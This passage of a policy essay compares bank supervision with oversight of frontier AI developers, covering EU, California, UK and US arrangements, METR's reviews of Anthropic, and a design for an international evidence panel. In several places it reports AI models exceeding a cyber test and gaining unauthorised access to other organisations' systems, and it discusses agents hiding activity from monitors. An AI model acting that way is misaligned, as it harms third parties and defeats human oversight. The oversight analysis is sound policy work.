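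The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, also receives some evidence without asking each time. Many large developers have signed a code of practice under which they send the Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used its power to evaluate a model.

The EU has a scientific panel of its own, separate from the UN's, to advise the AI Office. Its members can see developers' documents by a route that the European Commission's *Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* (2025) lays down in Article 17 and an accompanying recital:

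1. A panel member whom the panel has appointed as rapporteur for a task makes a request, with the support of at least a third of the members, and explains why the task requires the information.
2. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
3. If it agrees, it drafts a request for information, which the Commission sends to the developer.
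4. The rapporteur declares that they will use the documents only for the stated purpose, and describes how they will keep them confidential.
5. The AI Office makes the documents available through a secure system, for a limited time, to the rapporteur and the people contributing to the task. It can still refuse if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

This is the only arrangement in the table that lets independent scientists read documents a developer was legally obliged to supply. The secrecy conditions are reasonable and close to those bank supervisors set one another. The first step is harder to defend, because on a panel of 60, the largest the rules allow, a rapporteur who suspects a problem needs the support of 20 members, none of whom may have seen the documents. The European Systemic Risk Board has a similar difficulty when it must explain why it needs one firm's data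 without having seen them.

The AI Office also has a lot of discretion, since it can reject a request at the second step or the fifth. An official who worries about leaks could make the right of access nearly useless without breaking any rule. But the scientists do not have to stay on good terms with the developer to get the documents, which is a large advantage over every voluntary arrangement.

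### California's confidential reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer proposes another reasonable schedule. Outsiders rarely see this internal use, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

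Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports and summaries from California's public records rules. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

From January 2027 the Office must publish a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents. The report will not cover the quarterly risk summaries, so the public will not learn from it how developers judge their own risks. The Office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign authorities or international bodies.

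Anonymity will also be hard for California to achieve with so few companies, whereas the Basel Committee can merge the results of more than a hundred banks. Suppose six developers are large enough to report, and the yearly report describes one serious intrusion by a model into another firm's systems. If newspapers have already covered an intrusion by one developer's model, readers will assume, rightly or wrongly, that the report refers to it. The Office may have to choose between a report so general that nobody learns much and one that effectively names the developer.

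Even as a confidential channel, the law is limited. The developer decides what to put in the summary, and bank supervisors would find it strange that the law does not provide for anyone to visit the company and compare the summary with the full assessment.

### Government testers who rely on agreements

The British and American governments have concentrated on testing models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government redirected the center towards national security, including weaknesses in foreign AI systems.

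Hurel and her co-authors distinguish three levels of access, which affect how much a tester can learn. With black-box access, the tester can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers its weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and the developer's documentation. Hurel and her co-authors argue that developers limit access because they fear theft and leaks, which leaves evaluators without enough information. Google paid for the study, but evaluators also took part in its workshops, and the fear of theft is reasonable because a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model.

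A voluntary agreement can still produce findings that are unwelcome to the developer. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. On August 4, 2026, the institute reported that in 9 of 43 runs the model had gone beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside a second report from the institute, so the public has accounts from both the tester and the developer.

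The same case shows that outside testing carries risks of its own. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it then normally did in cyber tests. It has since stopped doing so. A bank examiner, by contrast, cannot cause a loss at another bank by reading a loan file.

"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on American developers. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which houses the American centre, used an export-control order to make Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide, as Tucker and colleagues recount in their July article. The suspension lasted 18 days. Knowing the department can do this gives developers good reason to cooperate with the centre's testers. But an order to switch off a model does not give anyone the right to read the developer's files. The department also reversed the order at its own discretion, so developers cannot easily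 predict when it will use the power again.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR usually gets more access to a company than it would through testing alone. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from items it identifies in the text.

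In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access permanent. He asked every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", cited bank supervision as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six people from METR were receiving company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

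Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can help a developer find incidents it had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some it had overlooked. These led it to a fourth case of its models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies (which METR itself disclosed), and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The third point is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings. The evaluators therefore resemble bank examiners in where they work, but they lack examiners' powers. Their access may still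 be useful, and METR's published reviews are the best evidence of what that access can achieve.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form. The report covers the company's models as of summer 2026, including one identified only as "Model 2". Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It based this argument on a series of claims, including that the models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

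METR's October 2026 review of this argument is the nearest thing in AI to a supervisor's public conclusion about a named firm. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only the internal version of the report. Anthropic engaged them before the October announcement, so they did not have the wider access it described. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. The reviewers changed some of their wording after Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions.

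The assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also gave them a lower opinion of its precautions than the public evidence would have.

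This is franker than most of what supervisors publish about a single bank. Readers learned that the conclusion was probably right, that the case for it was weak, and that the full evidence looked worse than the public part. They also learned that the reassurance is temporary, since the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited and will rise as models improve.

Anthropic's power to veto publication makes it harder to generalize from this review to other outside scrutiny. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have heard that it existed. Its publication without cuts is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic treated that review, but little evidence of how a developer would treat a damning one.

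METR's other reviews of Anthropic suggest that it does report unfavorable findings. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed only because it had other evidence, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted an unanswered question in a staff survey as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from the July models was low but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

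### When the firm decides what to withhold

METR had much better access for its November work, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks looking at performance data on released and unreleased models, as well as information on computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

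Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether any finding depended on the removed material.

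Anthropic gave a respectable reason, that the missing details could speed up other AI developers, which would harm more than Anthropic's profits if faster development is itself a danger. But the omission has a serious consequence for readers: those who doubt the estimate of "twice as fast" cannot examine the evidence that METR found most persuasive. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the factor of two.

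Bank supervisors also withhold evidence, but they decide what to withhold, whereas Anthropic made that decision about a review of itself. METR's right to tell readers about the cuts is a good partial remedy. It goes further than the IMF's general disclaimer that its technical notes may have deletions, but it works only as long as readers trust METR's account of what was cut.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trust in an evaluator should be enough at this stage. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, so an evaluator who reads the files in private has to rely on judgement because there is no standard to check against. Other scientists need to see the evidence to develop such standards. The argument for openness is therefore stronger here than for a bank's capital ratio, which supervisors around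 the world calculate in much the same way. It is less persuasive for details that would help a rival or an attacker.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who works by agreement with a developer also depends on that developer's employees feeling free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

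The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the messages and the investigation are not public. Both could be partly true. A company needs rules about sharing sensitive information, even with an approved evaluator, but those rules can also make staff afraid to volunteer anything awkward. Whatever happened, employees at any developer who think about telling an evaluator about a problem now have to wonder what might happen to them if they do.

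California's act protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

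## Which features of the financial model carry over to frontier AI

A developer can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Several writers want to fix this by copying more of the financial model. Regulators' legal powers would carry over fairly well if governments chose to create them, but the common measures, anonymized totals and rescue funds mostly would not.

### What each proposal would copy

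*AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024) quotes Pablo Hernández de Cos, who chaired the Basel Committee in January 2024 and has since become general manager of the BIS. He called the degree of coordination on financial stability "really remarkable" because other fields had nothing like it, and he thought AI policy could draw on this experience "to a certain extent". He was talking more about cooperation between governments than about confidential files.

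Other proposals would copy the role of the financial examiner. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as the power to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors would read developers' internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They could start with informal advice and later delay a release or revoke a licence. Wills favours this because nobody yet knows which detailed rules a developer should follow, and a supervisor can learn before it restricts anything.

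Bennett makes a related case on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He thinks regulators mainly need broad rights to information, continuous monitoring and deep knowledge of one company, and he finds the usual picture of them stationed in company offices somewhat misleading. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest US banking groups. METR's six people at Anthropic are a small team by comparison, and if Bennett is right, their desks matter less than anything else Anthropic has given them.

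*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes copying the system-wide view. A developer's testers or outside researchers would report a dangerous capability or security breach to a government office, which would rank its severity and pass it to a standing group of experts who already have a plan. The office would also look for patterns that no single developer can see, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two companies' models in one reporting period. Such a shared weakness resembles that of the ten banks that all held the same bond.

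Mehta would also require "buffers" for riskier models, by analogy with bank capital. These include more testing, tighter isolation from networks and slower deployment, and they would grow when capabilities surge across the industry. Mehta has not tested the scheme and proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that embedded evaluators lack independent pay, a known sequence of increasingly strong measures, and the power to act at the end of that sequence. It proposes a supervisor paid from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. The supervisor could block a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they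 might benefit if developers had to document more decisions.

Apart from Hernández de Cos, these writers mainly describe the layer that the UN panel lacks, an authority that has already obtained the files. Whether that authority could work as it does in banking depends on eight conditions:

| In banking | In frontier AI | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A bank needs a licence and must report | Few governments can compel developers | Legislation can fix it |
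| Banks get deposit insurance and central bank loans | Developers get neither | Breaks it for rescues, weakens it otherwise |
| Money is a common unit | Test results have none | Weakens it seriously |
| Each bank has a home supervisor | The United States has no equivalent for AI | Legislation can fix it |
| About thirty banks report to the hub | There are a handful of leading developers | Breaks the use of anonymous totals |
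| Old data become harmless | Some findings stay dangerous | Assessors can partly engineer around it |
| The main states cooperate | The leading states are rivals | Breaks pooling between them, weakens common standards |
| Firms usually change over years | Models change within months | Continuous supervision can mostly deal with it |

### Licences, and what banks get in return

Wills's substitute for a banking licence is a law that forbids developers to train a model above a set amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. Legislatures could pass such a law, so the current lack of a licence is not a fundamental difference from finance. Some developers are asking for mandatory rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wants mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic's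 *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to the disclosures that California and New York already require. Anthropic already does much of this voluntarily, so the new duties would add little to its burden.

Licensing cannot cover everyone who runs an AI model. Luke Budka of the consultancy Definition objected in Retail Banker International that hundreds of thousands of language models already run on personal computers. His objection is a good argument against supervising all AI, but a weaker one against supervising the few companies that train the most capable models.

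Until there is a law, Rosenbacke and colleagues would rely on a contract, and banking offers a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with one another, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion was presumably a serious penalty because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. No association of AI developers controls anything its members need as much, but Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of dealing with a developer. They concede that a contract would bind only those willing to sign it.

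In return for submitting to supervision, banks also get deposit insurance, which reassures their customers, and central bank loans if they are sound but short of cash. AI developers have no such bargain, so they have less reason to accept intrusive examiners. But governments can regulate without offering one, and Wills points out that they already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines.

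The rescue itself is much harder to replace. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can supply the financial system with large amounts of cash when banks' own buffers fail, but nobody can do anything equivalent once a misaligned model has spread.

A financial backstop helps regulators publish bad findings as well as handle emergencies. American supervisors could announce a $75 billion shortfall in 2009 partly because the Treasury was ready to fill it. The nearest equivalent in AI is delaying a model's release. If an assessor finds a danger in an unreleased model, the developer can hold the model back while it fixes the problem, so the finding can be announced together with a remedy. This requires the assessor to see the model early, and it does not help once anyone can download the model's weights.

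### Test results that nobody can add up

A supervisor can add one bank's loans to another's because both are sums of money, but AI has no such common unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even a widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities is lacking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't state the criteria for passing a test.

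Results can also look comparable when they are not. Suppose one developer finds that its model helps trained biologists complete 60 percent of the steps in a dangerous procedure, and another finds that its model helps untrained people complete 20 percent. The second model may be more dangerous, because there are far more untrained people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers can appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

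Mehta's remedy is to create a unit for measuring each model's potential to do damage. This potential would equal the computing power used to train the model, multiplied by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and reach. A model trained with 100 units of computing power and scored 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach would get 40. Mehta would also count hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals would count in full and an hour with black-box access as a fifth, so 1,000 hours of fully independent black-box testing would count as 200.

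Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders, but a deeper problem is that the formula scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If every developer doubled its models' autonomy at once, no score would change, even though the scheme is meant to detect this kind of shared build-up. Mehta's index of industry-wide surges might detect it, because the index also uses results from dangerous-capability tests and standard tests of AI agents.

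Like measures of AI risk, capital ratios are not a natural unit. Supervisors still find them useful, even though banks disagree about the risk of identical borrowers. This is a good but incomplete defense of measuring AI risk, because borrowers default every year and a supervisor can eventually compare a bank's estimates with its losses. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes to check estimates against.

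*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that developers report measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Such measures would let readers compare models' abilities, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that capability results cannot express risk on their own. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them.

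Assessors could make more progress by giving every developer the same test, as the Basel Committee did when it gave banks the same portfolios. Assessors would need to state what kind of attacker the test assumes and how much access the testers had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access that would help them describe the testers' access.

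Reverse stress testing, another banking method, may not need a common unit. The examiner starts with a failure and works back to what could cause it. For example, an assessor could ask each developer which safeguards would have to fail before a model could copy itself outside the company. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers the method useful when analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which it argues is usually the case with AI agents.

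The missing unit is therefore a serious obstacle to pooling or ranking developers' risks, but a smaller one to examining a single developer.

### Home supervisors and rival states

No American agency oversees a frontier developer as a whole, as a home supervisor does a bank. Mehta would divide the job between the government's export-control bureau and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but notes that neither has a mandate to require reports on AI incidents or enforce rules about them. Congress could give them that mandate. The task is simpler than in banking in one respect, because most frontier developers are based in two countries.

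Host countries may have even more power over AI developers than they have over foreign banks, where many depend on the home supervisor for information. The EU is a host for American models but can demand documents directly from their developers. Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that well-designed national laws can influence developers abroad. A small country would have much less influence if a developer could leave its market without losing much revenue.

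An international body could also assess governments instead of companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and monitors whether countries adopt them. Such a body would not need developers' secrets, but it would have little to assess in a country without an AI supervisor.

Andrew Bailey told the G20 in August 2026 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. Information about those risks, however, mostly stays within national borders. In *From principles to practice*, Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), who work at Italy's central bank, consider a comprehensive international agreement on AI unlikely in the near future, but argue that supervisors can still share expertise and develop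 common practices while their governments disagree.

China belongs to the Basel Committee, although its largest banks probably do not report to the International Data Hub. Rivals can evidently agree on common banking standards without sharing confidential files. For AI, common test methods are a good place to start, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes better evaluation of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest.

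Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. This shows that rivals can go further than sharing methods. But an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one. The files that reveal whether a model is dangerous may also reveal how its developer made it, so a confidential pool between the United States and China is unlikely for now. A pool among allies is more realistic, and Mehta thinks that basic agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would achieve a lot.

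### Few firms, and findings that stay dangerous

A published total hides individual figures much better when it covers thirty banks than when it covers five AI developers. If five developers report 40 serious security incidents in total, and three have already published figures that add up to 25, readers can work out that the other two had 15 between them. Each of those two can then subtract its own number to get its rival's exact figure.

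Statistical techniques can't hide much about five well-known companies, so an assessor would do better to name each developer and publish a carefully limited conclusion about it, as the Federal Reserve does with stress tests and METR did with Anthropic. The small number of firms is also an advantage, since a government could afford a dedicated team of supervisors for each one.

Confidential information also stays sensitive for longer in AI than in finance. A table of loans between banks becomes less sensitive as it ages, but instructions that a model gave for making a pathogen could be as dangerous in 2040 as they are today.

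Other findings do become safer. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) notes that the AI models that can find and exploit software weaknesses also help defenders find them faster. Once everyone has repaired a weakness, a report about it is much less useful to an attacker.

Assessors could separate the dangerous details from the history of each decision, including who knew about a problem, when they knew and what they did. That history could become public after some years, like old bank data. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow the contents of a record to be secret, but never its existence. Someone would still have to sort the documents, and officials who had made a mistake would be tempted to classify the evidence of it as dangerous.

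### Models that change within months

An IMF review takes up to two years, and by then a developer may have replaced the model under review. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. This is the best reply to the problem of speed, because a developer's security, its way of deciding on releases and its managers' response to warnings usually last longer than any one model. An examiner who knows the company well does not have to start again with each release.

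The new model still needs checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each generation took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Comparing the two would show what they call "review debt", when a developer starts on its next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures do not measure safety, because the time a review takes does not determine its quality.

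### The failures of 2008 and 2023

Financial supervision failed before the 2008 crisis and again in 2023, so finance may seem a strange field to copy. Defenders can correctly say that the public sees supervisors' failures but not their successes, so nobody can count the banks they corrected in time. However, the same defense would excuse almost any supervisor.

A better defence separates failures to obtain evidence from failures to act on it. In 2008 the authorities lacked data on the links between firms, though newer data collections now partly provide it. At Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, supervisors had plenty of evidence but acted too slowly or too weakly. An AI assessment body needs access to evidence and independence in reporting it, and bank supervisors have a better record of obtaining evidence than of acting on it. The failures to act are a bigger problem for the proposals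 by Wills and by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which would require supervisors to intervene.

The objection still has some force because economies recover from banking crises, but nobody can be sure that the world would recover from losing control of an advanced AI system. A method that usually works might be good enough for banks but not for AI. Mehta also worries that financial-style ratios could bring "the appearance of rigour" and give false assurance. These are good reasons to keep other safeguards and to be careful about declaring a model safe, but not to leave developers unexamined.

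### Capture by the industry or the state

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. An examiner may be lenient with a company in the hope of a job there, or may come to share its staff's views after years of working with them. Supervision is especially vulnerable because examiners have a lot of discretion and outsiders cannot see how they use it.

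The risk is probably greater in AI than in banking. Wills considers it especially serious when companies can pay much more than the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outside assessors generally have only a fraction of developers' staff and computing power, so they depend on the developers to help them understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner as a warning, because its regulator left the checking to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

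Banking offers some remedies for examiners who grow too trusting of the firms they oversee. Agencies can move examiners between firms every few years and make them wait before they take a job in the industry. But few people understand frontier models well, and a long waiting period would discourage some of them from becoming examiners. Asking every developer the same question has fewer drawbacks, and it makes a team that trusts one company too much compare that company's answers with the others'.

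How evaluators are chosen and paid also matters. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers, so that companies cannot pick the most lenient. The common fund proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues would address pay, and the two measures would work better together.

Companies can also shape the rules to their own advantage. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A company's self-interest does not make its proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to write the rules. Mehta would also scale the requirements to a developer's capabilities, so that compliance costs do not shut out smaller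 competitors.

Mehta also raises the opposite danger, that a government could abuse the supervisor by using safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, demanding secret access to their systems or punishing a company that had fallen out of favour. A worse government could later inherit the files and powers of a supervisor created with good intentions.

Mehta would legally restrict how officials use the reports and would exclude model weights and user data from them. Bank supervisors already accept similar limits when they share information. Mehta would also have the supervisor's powers expire unless the legislature renewed them. Legislators could then end the regime at each renewal if it had become abusive, though developers could also use the occasion to lobby against it even if it was effective.

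## A worked design for an international AI panel

An international panel would be harder to abuse if it had no power over developers and held few of their secrets. It could still learn much more than the UN panel does now if national bodies collected the evidence and answered its questions. The design below illustrates how this might work, though no government has proposed it. It assumes five frontier developers and uses only the parts of the financial model that carry over to AI.

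### From a list of gaps to a common form

The panel would first publish a list of the evidence it lacks. For each entry, it would specify the data, who holds them, who must obtain them and by when, as the G20's list did for most financial statistics.

The July 2026 list from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of research questions, such as how effective governance instruments are, on which the evidence "remains thin". Nobody can deliver an answer to such a question by a deadline. A more useful entry would be "records of AI agents getting past access restrictions at AI developers in 2027, held by the developers, for national institutes to collect by March 2028".

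Some of the missing data may already be in a government's files. The Irving Fisher Committee's *Data-sharing* (2015), a guide by central bank statisticians, recommends starting from a catalogue of what authorities already collect. For AI, the catalogue would be short, but it would include the confidential reports that California and the EU receive from developers. The list of missing data has failed if the same entry appears three years in a row with no progress, or if officials mark an entry as closed when someone has only announced a plan.

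The panel would then design one form for every developer, like the template that large banks fill in for the hub in Basel. It would have four parts:

| Part of the form | What the developer reports | Why a bare number would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Date, severity, how the developer found out, and whether anyone else's systems were affected | A developer that looks harder finds more |
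| Evaluation results | The score, the exact version tested, the tools it had and the kind of attacker assumed | The same model can do much more with internet access |
| Safeguards | What each safeguard should stop, and how often testers got past it | A safeguard that nobody has tested has no recorded failures |
| Internal use | How many agents work inside the company, what they can reach and what share of them the company monitors | Unmonitored agents generate no incident reports |

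The second row follows the UN panel's view that evaluators should assess the whole system in use, including its tools, environment and users, and not only the model.

Before collecting real data, the panel could ask all five developers to classify the same ten invented incidents, much as the Basel Committee gave banks identical portfolios. If one developer calls eight of them serious and another calls only three, the definitions are not ready to use.

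### Who collects the evidence and who reads it

Each developer would send its form to the AI institute in its home country, as banks report to their home authorities. The institute would check the answers and ask follow-up questions. It might be lenient with a national champion, so a second country's institute should recheck a sample every year. Frequent disagreement between the two institutes would be a warning sign.

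A voluntary scheme can also lose participants without the public noticing. In METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026, any developer could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR disclosed this, and also said that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These were reasonable concessions for a first attempt, and the companies had no right to veto the public report. A permanent panel should be stricter, naming the developers it has asked to take part before it collects any information, and afterwards naming any that did not reply.

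The institutes would send the completed forms to a small shared hub. As in Basel, access would depend on the reader:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Home institute | Everything the developer supplied, including test records and transcripts |
| Hub staff | All the completed forms |
| Panel members with no ties to a developer | All the completed forms and the institutes' notes, under a duty of secrecy |
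| Governments, at a closed briefing | The conclusions, exact totals and some details that are too sensitive to publish |
| The public | The conclusions and an account of what the panel withheld |

Replacing the developers' names with codes would do little to hide their identities when there are only five of them. The Irving Fisher Committee treats anonymisation as a fallback even for banks, partly because of its cost.

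The hub would store only forms, not model weights. This would avoid the risk of model theft, one of seven security risks that Hurel and colleagues list in giving outsiders access to frontier models. The hub would still face risks from accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work is done. Permissions should therefore expire when each task ends.

A leak would be the hub's most obvious failure, but the hub could also be so careful that nobody learns anything from it. To make excessive caution visible, it should publish each year how many requests it received, how many it refused and how long it took to answer the rest.

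The raw evidence would stay inside the institutes. To find out how often developers' monitoring misses an agent that hides its activity, for example, the panel would write the question and the method. The institutes would then run the analysis on their own records, as some national authorities do for the IMF. Before the results were released, someone would check that they did not reveal confidential information, as statistical offices already do when researchers analyse confidential data. The panel would also include a few invented records with known answers in the analysis, to check that each institute had followed the method.

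Finally, the panel would publish a report and brief governments in private, much as the IMF does. The report and the briefings should reach the same conclusions. If ministers hear that a risk is serious while the public reads that it is moderate, the arrangement has failed, and outsiders would have no way to tell. An independent reviewer who has seen both should therefore state publicly whether the conclusions match. The panel should also keep a written record of each briefing and release it after ten years.

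### What a total of 80 incidents gives away

Suppose the five developers report 40, 30, 5, 3 and 2 serious incidents, and the panel publishes only the total, 80. The second developer subtracts its own 30 and learns that the other four had 50 between them. If it assumes that its main rival had nearly all of these, it will estimate the rival's figure at 50, 25 percent above the true figure of 40.

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the common rules statistical offices use to decide whether a total like this is safe to publish. The simplest usually requires at least three contributors, so a total from five developers passes.

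The handbook recommends a stricter test, the *p*% rule, for sensitive data. It measures how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest. A total is unsafe if

total − largest − second largest < *p*% of the largest.

Here the left side is 80 − 40 − 30 = 10. The office can publish the total if it sets *p* at 10, which makes the right side 4, but not if it sets *p* at 30, which makes the right side 12. It can publish the total only if *p* is 25 or lower. An office picks a higher *p* for more sensitive data and keeps the value secret.

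A *p* of 10 would be too lenient here, because the second developer may know more than its own figure. Suppose it knows from news coverage that the three smallest developers had between 8 and 12 incidents in total. It can then estimate the largest developer's figure at between 38 and 42, which is within 5 percent of the truth. A variant of the rule accounts for this kind of knowledge, and the total of 80 would fail it.

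The panel could protect the developers better by publishing less:

| What the panel publishes | What the second developer can work out | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| The total, 80 | The largest developer had at most 50 | The spread between developers |
| A range, "50 to 100" | The other four had 20 to 70 between them | Most changes, since a rise from 55 to 95 would not show |
| The total, three years late | The largest had at most 50 three years ago | The chance to act on the figure while it is current |
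| "Two of the five had more than 20" | Exactly one other developer had more than 20 | The scale, since 21 and 210 look the same |

The number of developers above a threshold is probably the best figure for a yearly report. It hides each developer's exact figure but still shows whether the problem is confined to one company. The panel would have to fix the threshold in advance so that it couldn't choose one that made the year look good. The count would also fail to protect confidentiality in an extreme year, because a result of five out of five would reveal that every developer was above the threshold.

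The panel could add the exact total after three years so researchers can follow the trend. If one developer's problems are serious enough on their own, the panel should publish a finding that names the developer instead of reporting them only as part of a count.

### A model public finding

An invented finding based on the same five developers might read:

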